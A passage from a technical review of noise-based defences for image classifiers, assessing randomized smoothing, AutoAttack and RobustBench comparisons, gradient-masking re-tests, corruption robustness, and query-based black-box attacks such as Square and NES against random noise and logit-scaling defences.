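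For a network with noise on its input, the resulting classifier is almost the same as randomized smoothing, except that the share of votes needed to win can differ from one half, and the best threshold may be quite different. In the case of wide mistakes above, a rule that answers "class 1" whenever at least one of the two classifiers does would get every such image of class 1 right and every such image of the other class wrong. If there are equal numbers of such images in each class, the rule is only as accurate as the coin toss.

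The argument fails with three classes. Take three images, each of a different class, placed so that the attacker can turn any two of them into the same altered image but can't do this with all three. A deterministic classifier must give each of the three shared images a single label, so it can be robust on only one of the originals, for a robust accuracy of 1/3. A random classifier can toss a coin between the two possible classes at each shared image, which gives every original a robust accuracy of 1/2.

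With two classes, this kind of triangle can't arise, because two of the three images would share a class and wouldn't conflict. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* to study the multiclass problem for discrete data distributions, and conclude that randomness can play a crucial role in robustness in that setting. Whether it does for photographs depends on how often three or more classes conflict in this way within the attacker's size limit. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, people can still easily tell the altered images apart, so such conflicts are probably rare. If so, a deterministic classifier could in principle be robust on nearly all of these images, and the case for randomness would depend on what is practical to train and run.

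## Whether the gains hold against stronger baselines

The best-known noise defences date from 2017 to 2020 and were compared with the adversarial training of that time. Deterministic networks have become much more robust since then. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the current leader has 73.7%. A defence that added five points to the old baseline may add nothing to a new one, or may use more computation than a better network would.

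### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison is fair if both defences use the same architecture and training images, need similar amounts of computation to train and run, and face the same attack. Published tables often fail several of these conditions. One by Eustratiadis and colleagues mixes architectures, PGD attacks of 7 to 20 steps, and methods with and without adversarial training. For ResNet-18, it lists accuracy under attack as 56.3% for Learn2Perturb and 56.6% for TRADES, which uses no noise.

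The extra forward passes are easy to overlook. A ResNet-18 needs about 0.56 billion multiplications to classify a CIFAR-10 image, and every noise draw repeats them. The accuracies below are for one deterministic method that RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists at several network sizes, each trained with a million generated images:

| Network | Billion multiplications per prediction | Accuracy under AutoAttack, no noise |
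|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, one pass | 0.56 | 56.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10, one pass | 5.2 | 60.73% |
| ResNet-18, ten noise draws | 5.6 | – |
| ResNet-18, fifty noise draws | 28 | – |
| WideResNet-70-16, one pass | 39 | 64.20% |

Ten draws through the small network use slightly more computation than one pass through the WideResNet-28-10, so the noise would have to add at least 4 points to justify the extra computation. For fifty draws, the minimum gain needed is somewhere between 4 and 7.5 points.

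The noisy network does have some advantages. It uses the same set of about 11 million weights for every draw, while the WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million and takes about nine times as much computation per training step. The draws can also run in parallel, so a defender with spare hardware needn't wait longer for an answer.

Extra draws take little extra computation if the noise enters just before the last layer, as in weight-covariance alignment, because the defender can run the earlier layers once. However, when Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged ten draws, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.4% to 68.8%.

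### How AutoAttack works

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They wanted a test that doesn't depend on how well, or how willingly, the authors of a defence tune their attacks. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to change:

1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, and halves them if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best point so far.
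2. The same method with a different loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.
4. Square, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It sees only the network's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries.

The loss in the second attack corrects a problem with the scale of the logits. In its simpler, untargeted form, it is

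$$-\frac{Z_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

where $Z_y$ is the logit of the true class, and $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, with the true class first. The loss is −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if the network multiplies all its logits by ten. Cross-entropy would fall from 0.14 to about two billionths, leaving PGD with almost no gradient to follow.

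Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published papers. Accuracy under the attack was lower than the papers had reported for all but one network, and more than ten points lower for 13. Good adversarially trained networks typically lost about three points.

For randomized defences, they averaged 20 gradients at every step, or 4,000 gradients per image over the two PGD attacks. They modified Square to accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 passes. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that fresh noise would often return the image to its correct class.

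AutoAttack is less reliable on randomized networks than on deterministic ones. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traces one problem to AutoAttack's stopping rule, which ends the attack on an image after a single wrong answer. If the network misclassifies that altered image on only 10% of draws, the final test will usually count it as correct. When AutoAttack instead evaluated each candidate 20 times and kept the most damaging one, its results came close to those of 20-step PGD with ten-draw averages.

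*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that AutoAttack did much less damage to random transformation defences than an ordinary attack that averages gradients. AutoAttack's "random" mode, which keeps only the two PGD attacks and averages over 20 draws, was weaker still. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), however, AutoAttack worked as expected on an ensemble that picked one of several diverse networks at random.

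*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggests fixing one noise draw and confirming that the attack beats the resulting deterministic network, then gradually restoring the randomness and watching the success rate fall. If the attack fails even with the noise fixed, the attack is probably faulty.

### RobustBench and its ban on random predictions

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built the *RobustBench* leaderboard around AutoAttack. They rerun AutoAttack on every submitted network and also record the network's accuracy under any other attack that lowers it further. They accept only classifiers with a "fully deterministic forward pass".

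Croce and colleagues give this rule because gradient averaging often works against random defences but isn't always sufficient, and because noise also makes query attacks less precise. They add that a random network can give different answers to the same image, so its robust accuracy isn't quite the same quantity as a deterministic network's. They acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness, and say they will lift the rule if someone finds a reliable standard test.

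The rule excludes random self-ensembling, parametric noise injection, Learn2Perturb and the noisy residual ensembles, so their absence from the leaderboard is not evidence against them. But it also means they have not had the routine independent testing that deterministic defences get. Noisy feature mixing is eligible because it adds noise only during training. A network that averages over a fixed set of noise patterns should be eligible too, since it always gives the same output for the same input.

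AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points more than the gradient attacks do. For weight-covariance alignment, accuracy under 100-restart PGD and accuracy under Square differed by 22 points.

### How far the baseline has moved

These are some of the main steps on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
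|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra images and a larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
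| 2024 | 300 million generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row is the network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and the leaderboard has no entry newer than 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a survey of the leaderboard, lists a different network as the most robust, at 75.28%. That network adds a MeanSparse step to the 2024 leader, and an attack better adapted to it lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the 2024 leader's.

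Training images made the largest difference. In a 2020 study, a WideResNet-70-16 scored 65.87% when trained with extra images and 57.14% without them. Later entries used generated images instead. With the same architecture, a million of these gave 64.20%, a hundred million gave 66.10%, and 50 million from a better diffusion model gave 70.69%. The training methods differed somewhat, but image quality seems to matter at least as much as quantity. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training smooths a network much more around its training images than around new ones.

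Better loss functions helped more at first than they do now. TRADES scored nine points higher than the 2018 network with the same architecture, although some of that gain may come from better training in general. By 2020, ordinary adversarial training with early stopping had reached 53.42% on a network twice as wide. In 2024, a new loss function added only 0.4 points to a WideResNet-28-10 trained on 20 million generated images.

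According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), accuracy on this test levels off near 90% as networks and datasets grow, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people. The room for improvement is therefore smaller than the gap to 100%.

Robustness still lowers clean accuracy, but by less than it used to. Bunzel found that the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The ten most robust averaged 93.65%, about 6 points below the best ordinary classifier. Noise methods are often promoted as having better clean accuracy than adversarial training, but the adversarially trained noise defences mostly reached 82% to 87%, well below the average for those ten networks.

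### Independent re-tests of the noise methods

Only one of the four main noise methods seems to have an independent AutoAttack result. For the others, the best available evidence comes from attacks that average gradients. The table includes two related methods as well, and all results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 unless the row gives another dataset:

| Method | Claimed | Re-tested | Attack in the re-test |
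|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy residual ensemble, five ResNet20s | 51.48% | 45.56% | AutoAttack, 20 draws |
| Parametric noise injection, ResNet-18 | 49.4% | 13.7% | 100 steps, averaged over draws and nearby points |
| Learn2Perturb, ResNet-18 | 56.1% | 20.5% | 100-step PGD |
| Random self-ensembling | 40.0% | No comparable figure | – |
| *Adv-BNN*, STL-10, limit 0.035 | 37.6% | 30.3% | 150 steps, averaged over draws |
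| Weight-covariance alignment, ResNet-18 | 71.4% | 37.6% | 100 steps, averaged over draws and nearby points |

Whether the gains hold is least clear for random self-ensembling. Liu and colleagues tested it mainly with the C&W attack, and the 40.0% figure comes from a comparison table by Rakin and colleagues. The gradient-averaging re-test in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* used a different network, so its figures aren't comparable.

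The noisy residual ensemble's 45.56% would rank about 78th of 98 on the leaderboard, which is respectable for a network with 1.35 million weights. The 2018 network just below it has 46 million. But most of the ensemble's advantage over small deterministic networks probably disappears. If AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the original paper's noise-free networks by the usual three points, a ResNet20 would score about 43% and a ResNet44 about 46%. The ResNet44 would match the ensemble with half as many weights and less than half the computation. Nobody seems to have run this comparison.

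Learn2Perturb would rank about 66th on the leaderboard if the 53.34% that Jeddi and colleagues measured with averaged gradients were correct. That would be very good for a ResNet-18, since the best one listed that was trained without extra or generated images scores 52.48%. However, the drop to 20.5% under a longer attack makes the 53.34% hard to believe.

The re-tests of parametric noise injection and Learn2Perturb on CIFAR-10 didn't include an adversarially trained network without noise. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, supply this control for parametric noise injection. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without noise on the weights, then attacked both versions with ten steps of PGD and five restarts:

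| Limit | Network | Clean | PGD, one draw | PGD, averaged over 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | No noise | 82.90% | 65.44% | – |
| 2/255 | Noise | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| 4/255 | Noise | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

At 4/255, the noise appeared to add almost ten points, but under the averaged attack the noisy network was more than six points worse than the ordinary one. Popovic and colleagues got the same result with all five versions of the method they tried, and with a vision transformer trained on all of ImageNet. The drop was smaller for the transformer, at 1.3 points for the main version, but that attack averaged only five draws.

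The noisy ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images, probably because noise during training weakened the training attacks as well and so made the adversarial training milder. That would raise clean accuracy and lower true robustness, as training with a smaller perturbation limit does.

Popovic and colleagues also conclude that a defence can rely on gradient masking without showing any of the five common signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. Their example is the method of Rakin and colleagues, who had correctly argued that it showed none of these signs. Jeddi and colleagues cite the absence of the same five signs in support of Learn2Perturb.

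Some defences based on feature noise have held up better. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) combines feature noise with adversarial training and reports that attacks using averaged gradients did no more damage than ordinary PGD. Accuracy was stable up to 1,000 attack steps with ten restarts, and Square and transfer attacks were weaker than gradient attacks. These are the right checks, although the defence's own developers ran them.

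### Adding noise to a network that is already robust

Recent papers claim very large gains from noise on top of adversarial training. Liu, Gagnon and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance DNN Adversarial Robustness and Efficiency via Injecting Noise to Non-Essential Neurons*, estimate each layer's outputs with a cheap low-precision calculation. They compute the largest outputs exactly and leave the rough estimates in place of the others, so the approximation error serves as the noise:

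$$z' = z\odot m + \tilde z\odot(1-m)$$

Here $z$ holds the exact outputs, $\tilde z$ the estimates, and $m$ is 1 for the outputs worth computing exactly and 0 for the rest. With estimates for 90% of the outputs of a ResNet-18, the reported gain is 15.6 points under AutoAttack, with 82.6% fewer bit operations. This avoids the usual objection about added computation, since the noisy predictions require less of it.

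The robustness gain is much harder to accept. Adversarially trained ResNet-18s typically score about 48% under AutoAttack, so a gain of that size would give about 63%. The best ResNet-18 on the leaderboard scores 58.50%, after training on 100 million generated images. Other claimed scores are even higher, at 70.0% for the trained modules of Ye and colleagues, 73.56% for the random weights of Ma and colleagues, and 84.52% for the method with noise in both the features and the classifier. The last score would put a ResNet-18 almost 11 points ahead of the best network on the leaderboard, which is a far larger model.

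Noise may provide robustness that 300 million extra training images did not, but it is much more likely that the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. AutoAttack is weakest against this kind of defence, and in the papers that introduced two of these methods it did less damage than PGD, which is a warning sign.

Ahmadi and colleagues reported 67.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a related defence, a vote of 11 ResNet-18s with fixed random filters. The vote is deterministic, so it appears to satisfy RobustBench's rule, and the result would be easy to check. The best RobustBench entry without extra or generated images scores 58.09%, so the vote would beat it by about nine points if the 11 networks used only the standard training set.

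Three deterministic additions to strong networks show what can happen when the test improves. Each appeared to raise accuracy under AutoAttack, and each ended up below the network it had started from:

| Addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural differential equation block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
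| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The successful attack on the first addition included adversarial examples made on the original network. The same test works for any noise added to a finished network. The tester makes adversarial examples on the noise-free version, where the gradients are exact, and checks whether the noisy version classifies them correctly.

A noisy defence from 2024 fell much further. "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines a network's internal predictions at several noisy image resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking, and reduced its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. (Attackers make mistakes too. An earlier version of their report allowed perturbations ten times too large because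 of a bug, which they corrected.)

The evidence is better for more modest uses of noise. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021), shaped noise raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy from 31% to 47% under a kind of attack not used in training, which limits the sum of the absolute changes and so allows large changes to a few values. Accuracy fell by about 2 points, to 45%, under the usual maximum-norm attack, and by 5 points on clean inputs. Noise may therefore help against attacks that the training left out, even if it doesn't help against the one it included.

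In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, random input transformations added substantial robustness on CIFAR-10, and more when combined with adversarial training, but the defended networks were not robust on Imagenette.

A defence can also use noise only in the training objective. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) optimises over random weights and uses a Taylor expansion to approximate how the noise affects the loss. It reports better clean and robust accuracy than the leading adversarial training methods at the time. This is a more plausible way to improve a strong network than disturbing its predictions, but the top models on RobustBench rank highly mainly because of their training data and size.

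### Natural corruptions

Noise training has a stronger record on natural corruptions, where there is no attacker to mislead. The main question is how much of the gain is confined to corruptions that are themselves noise. Three of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C are Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. The figures that Rusak and Erichson and their colleagues report with and without these types imply the following accuracies for a ResNet-50:

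| Training | Three noise corruptions | Twelve other corruptions | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 27% | 42.3% | 39.2% |
| Gaussian noise | About 59% | 47.1% | 49.4% |
| AugMix | About 40% | 50.5% | 48.3% |
| NoisyMix | About 52% | 52.4% | 52.3% |

Gaussian noise training beats AugMix, which adds no noise, by 1.1 points overall, but only because of the noise corruptions. AugMix is 3.4 points better on the rest, which include blur, weather and compression. The noise corruptions make up a fifth of the test but account for about three fifths of the overall gain from Gaussian noise training.

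NoisyMix beats AugMix by about 12 points on the noise corruptions and 1.9 on the others. It also mixes features, so the 1.9 points may not come from the noise, and its lead on the other corruptions nearly vanished in the fine-tuning experiment on CIFAR-10. Noisy feature mixing therefore seems worth adding to strong augmentation if the images are likely to be noisy, for example because they were taken in low light. For other corruptions, most of the gain comes from the augmentation.

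RobustBench also ranks networks by their average accuracy over all types and severities of corruption. A method can therefore rank higher by improving only on the noise types, so accuracy on each type is more informative. Croce and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks tend to do significantly better than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10-C, especially if they were trained against Euclidean attacks. This makes adversarial training a serious competitor to noise injection on CIFAR-10-C, but it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C in experiments by Rusak and colleagues and by Erichson and colleagues.

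The comparison with large pretrained models is still missing. The main ImageNet results for noise training and noisy feature mixing use a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone. A model pretrained on hundreds of millions of varied photographs may already handle much of what the noise helps a smaller model handle, and these experiments don't measure how much benefit would remain.

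## Whether noise helps against attackers who can only send queries

Many attackers can only send images to an online service and work from its answers. A defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands these weaker ones, so the interesting cases are the noise defences that failed against white-box attacks. They may still protect a network from an attacker who sees only its noisy outputs.

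### Attacking without the gradient

If the service returns class scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and watching the loss. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, describe the simplest version, which treats each colour value separately:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

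Here $e_i$ changes only value $i$. A full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries. Attacks such as NES save queries by moving all the values at once in a random direction $u$ and averaging $\frac{L(x+\mu u)-L(x)}{\mu}\,u$ over a few dozen directions.

Random search doesn't need the gradient. AutoAttack's Square attack, for example, keeps a random change only if it reduces the true class's score relative to the highest score among the other classes. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that the attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on every image, after an average of 115 queries. The perturbation limit was 0.05 per colour value (about 13/255), as in most of the experiments below.

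When a service returns only a label, the attacker picks a direction, finds the distance to the decision boundary by binary search, and looks for directions in which the boundary is closer. To test a new direction, the attacker moves the image in that direction by the shortest distance found so far and discards the direction if the label doesn't change.

### Why a little noise hurts

All these attacks compare two nearly identical images. Suppose the true class leads by 0.900 on the current image and by 0.898 on a candidate that is slightly better for the attacker. If the defender's noise shifts each lead by a random amount with standard deviation 0.01, the measured difference between the two leads has a standard deviation of 0.014, seven times the real improvement. The attacker then picks the better image only 56% of the time.

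Noise also disrupts random search, which keeps the lowest lead seen so far and accepts only changes that lower it further. One lucky draw of the noise can make that lead so low that the search then rejects real improvements. A labels-only attack spends most of its queries near the decision boundary, where noise flips labels most easily, and one wrong label can make a binary search discard the half that contains the boundary.

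### Random noise defence

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\nu$ to every image the service receives. Their analysis depends on the ratio of $\nu$ to the attacker's step size $\mu$. For attacks that estimate the gradient, their bound on the number of queries grows as

$$\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu}+\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\right)^2$$

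Noise equal to the step size raises the bound about sixfold, and noise ten times as large raises it about 230-fold.

This is an upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs, whereas a defender would want a lower bound. The theorem on random search has the same weakness, since it gives an upper bound on how often the noise can mislead the attacker. The analysis shows which quantities matter but does not guarantee any protection.

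The attacker can respond by taking larger steps. With noise and steps both at 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) had reported that small noise neutralised most of eight query attacks, but Qin and colleagues think such results overestimate the defence because they don't account for larger steps. However, larger steps also make the attacker's estimate of the slope less accurate. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

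The defender can respond by adding more noise, but this lowers clean accuracy. To limit the loss, Qin and colleagues first fine-tune the network on noisy images. The table shows results for the Square attack with 10,000 queries, after they tuned the attacker's step size and let the attacker average up to ten repeats. They report the share of attacks that failed, which I multiplied by clean accuracy to get approximate robust accuracy.

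| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | ImageNet clean | ImageNet attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 2% | 74.9% | 0% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 11% | 73.0% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning, then input noise of 0.05 | 92.4% | 35% | 71.2% | 10% |
| Random self-ensembling | 84.1% | 20% | – | – |
| Parametric noise injection | 87.2% | 53% | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 45% | 61.6% | 10% |
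| Adversarial training with input noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 64% | 58.2% | 22% |

Noise alone is a weak defence against the Square attack, but combining it with adversarial training adds 19 points on CIFAR-10 and about 13 on ImageNet. Such gains mostly disappeared in the white-box tests with properly averaged gradients.

Noise weakens query attacks as well as gradient attacks, so a low success rate for Square, the query attack in AutoAttack, doesn't rule out gradient masking in a noisy defence.

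### Noise in the hidden features

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to a hidden layer instead, again without retraining. If the loss is roughly linear and the attacker tries random Gaussian steps, their analysis implies that the attacker judges a step wrongly with probability

$$\frac1\pi\arctan\left(\sqrt2\;\frac{\nu}{\mu}\;\frac{\|\nabla_h L\|}{\|\nabla_x L\|}\right)$$

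where $\nabla_h L$ is the gradient with respect to the noisy features. For input noise the last fraction is 1, so noise equal to the step size misleads the attacker 30% of the time, and noise ten times as large does so 48% of the time. The limit is 50%, which is pure guessing.

A good layer for the noise is one where it disturbs the scores a lot but rarely changes the predicted class. Nguyen and colleagues find that deeper layers often offer a better balance than the input. They compared the two at similar clean accuracy, allowing a loss of about 2 points on ImageNet and 4 on CIFAR-10. These are the robust accuracies after 10,000 Square queries on 1,000 images:

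| Network | ImageNet, input noise | ImageNet, feature noise | CIFAR-10, input noise | CIFAR-10, feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 39.8% | 41.5% | 54.8% | 53.4% |
| VGG19 | 17.8% | 22.2% | 39.8% | 62.8% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 66.0% | 69.0% | 68.8% | 66.1% |
| ViT (transformer) | 60.9% | 62.9% | 61.1% | 65.6% |

Without noise, every network scored 0.2% or less. The choice of layer made a large difference only for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. Most of the other differences are close to the sampling error.

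### Averaging repeated queries

The attacker in that table did not average. Sending each image $M$ times divides the variance of its average score by $M$. If the real difference between two scores is $\Delta$ and the noise in each score has standard deviation $s$, judging the comparison correctly 95% of the time takes about

$$M = 2\left(\frac{1.645\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

repeats of each image. For the difference of 0.002 in the earlier example:

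| Noise in each score | Correct with one query per image | Repeats per image for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 76% | 6 |
| 0.005 | 61% | 34 |
| 0.01 | 56% | 136 |
| 0.02 | 53% | 542 |

Doubling the noise quadruples the number of times an attacker must repeat each query to make a reliable comparison. At a noise level of 0.01, an attack that normally takes 115 queries would take about 16,000. But a step five times as large would produce a difference of about 0.01 and cut the number of repeats to six. An attack can also succeed even if many of its comparisons are wrong.

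In practice, averaging works well for the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet50 with 10,000 queries, made up of 1,000 queries repeated ten times each. Robust accuracy fell to 13.3% with input noise and 21.1% with feature noise. Networks with slightly less noise had kept 48.8% and 52.8% respectively against 10,000 queries without repeats. Most of the apparent robustness therefore depended on the attacker not averaging over repeated queries.

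In Qin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, averaging ten repeats of each query cut the Square attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% within the same total of 10,000 queries. This result doesn't support their description of the effect of averaging as limited. Averaging didn't help the NES attack on ImageNet, probably because it left too few queries for the many steps that attack needs.

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, tested random noise defence against an attacker allowed 100,000 queries, with ten repeats at each of 10,000 steps. They report that the noise raised robust accuracy from 32.2% to 53.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.8% to 18.1% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The noise therefore helped considerably even against a persistent attacker, but both networks had adversarial training, so these results don't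 show whether it helps networks without adversarial training.

They propose replacing the noise with a random crop, resized to the original dimensions, or a random rotation of up to 10 degrees. Cropping scored 53.5% on CIFAR-10 and 27.5% on ImageNet, and rotation scored 54.4% and 25.6%. The ImageNet gains are clear, while the 0.9-point gain on CIFAR-10 is well within sampling error for 1,000 images. Athalye and colleagues had already broken random resizing with white-box access, so these transformations are useful only if the weights stay secret.

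Ali and colleagues also conclude that random noise defence is "significantly vulnerable" to an attacker who repeats each query 50 times. But they tested ten and 50 repeats on different networks, and even with 50, noise raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 36.1% to 46.1%. That gain depended on the defender also averaging 50 passes per prediction. With one pass, accuracy was 37.4%, partly because the noisy network will sometimes misclassify one of the thousands of candidates an attacker tests by chance.

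### Randomizing the scores

A defender can alter the scores a network returns without changing the network itself. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by a random number $m$, drawn afresh for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. This preserves the order of the classes, so clean accuracy stays the same, but it changes the confidence. If there are two classes and the top one leads by one logit, its probability is 62% at $m=0.5$ and 99.995% at $m=10$.

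With 10,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Square succeeded on 43% of images when $m$ came from the wider range, compared with 66% with noise added to the logits, 71% with feature noise and 79% with input noise of 0.02. In another test, its success rate against the scaled logits stayed at 44.5% as the budget rose from 1,000 to 5,000 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine robustness. I think the attack more likely got stuck on a lucky score, because averaging 25 to 100 repeats raised its success rate to between 70% and 76%. The defence still did better than the other kinds of noise, against which the same attack had success rates from 84% to at least 95%.

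An attacker who knows the defence may not need to average. Scaling multiplies every gap between two logits by the same $m$, so AutoAttack's loss, a ratio of two such gaps, would not depend on $m$. The attacker could also compute this loss from probabilities, since the differences between their logarithms equal the gaps between the scaled logits, unless $m$ is so large that the smaller probabilities round to zero. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits and that the attacker knows the defence, but their adaptive attack only averages.

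Other recent defences are deterministic, so attackers cannot repeat queries to average out noise. An earlier method, AAA, alters the model's scores so that an attacker's progress often looks like a step backwards. An attacker can defeat it by reversing direction whenever progress stops. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) reports that this tactic lowered accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% on ImageNet, and proposes a discontinuous version that is harder to follow in either direction.

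In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) compute scores that point the attacker away from the true gradient. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the Square attack succeeded on 31% of images against this defence, compared with 47% against random logit scaling and 81% against input noise of 0.01. The method also did best in their adaptive tests, but those used averaging, which targets random defences, and direction reversal, which targets AAA. Neither was designed to break the new method, so the comparison favours it.

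### Where the threat model is realistic

Noise is most useful when a service has to return scores, keeps its weights private and limits queries. An attack on an undefended network can succeed after about a hundred queries, so a limit of 1,000 would not stop it, but noise can raise the number of queries needed above the limit. The service can also look for long runs of similar images, which get longer when an attacker averages over repeated queries to cancel the noise. However, Ali and colleagues cite attacks that evade this kind of detection by choosing queries that aren't too similar. An attacker with several accounts may also get round a per-account limit.

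Many services could return only a label, which stops score-based attacks without any noise. It also makes it pointless to randomize scores while preserving the top class, because the attacker sees the same labels the original network would give. Noise added to inputs or features does affect labels. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 ResNet50, input noise raised accuracy under SignFlip, a labels-only attack, from 20.5% to 85.5%, and feature noise raised it to 82.5%. Another labels-only attack, RayS, was more effective against these defences than the score-based attacks were. The researchers tested averaging over repeated queries only for score-based attacks, so the SignFlip figures may be too high for an attacker who repeats each query and takes the majority label.

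A more serious gap is that Qin and colleagues leave out substitute models, because attackers rarely have the target's training data. That assumption is reasonable for a network trained on private medical scans, but much less so for one that a company has fine-tuned from a public model. The attacker can compute exact gradients on the substitute, where the target's noise and query limits have no effect. Noise may still restore the correct label for images that barely cross the target's decision boundary, but the attacker can push them further across it, as Dziedzic and Krishnan did.
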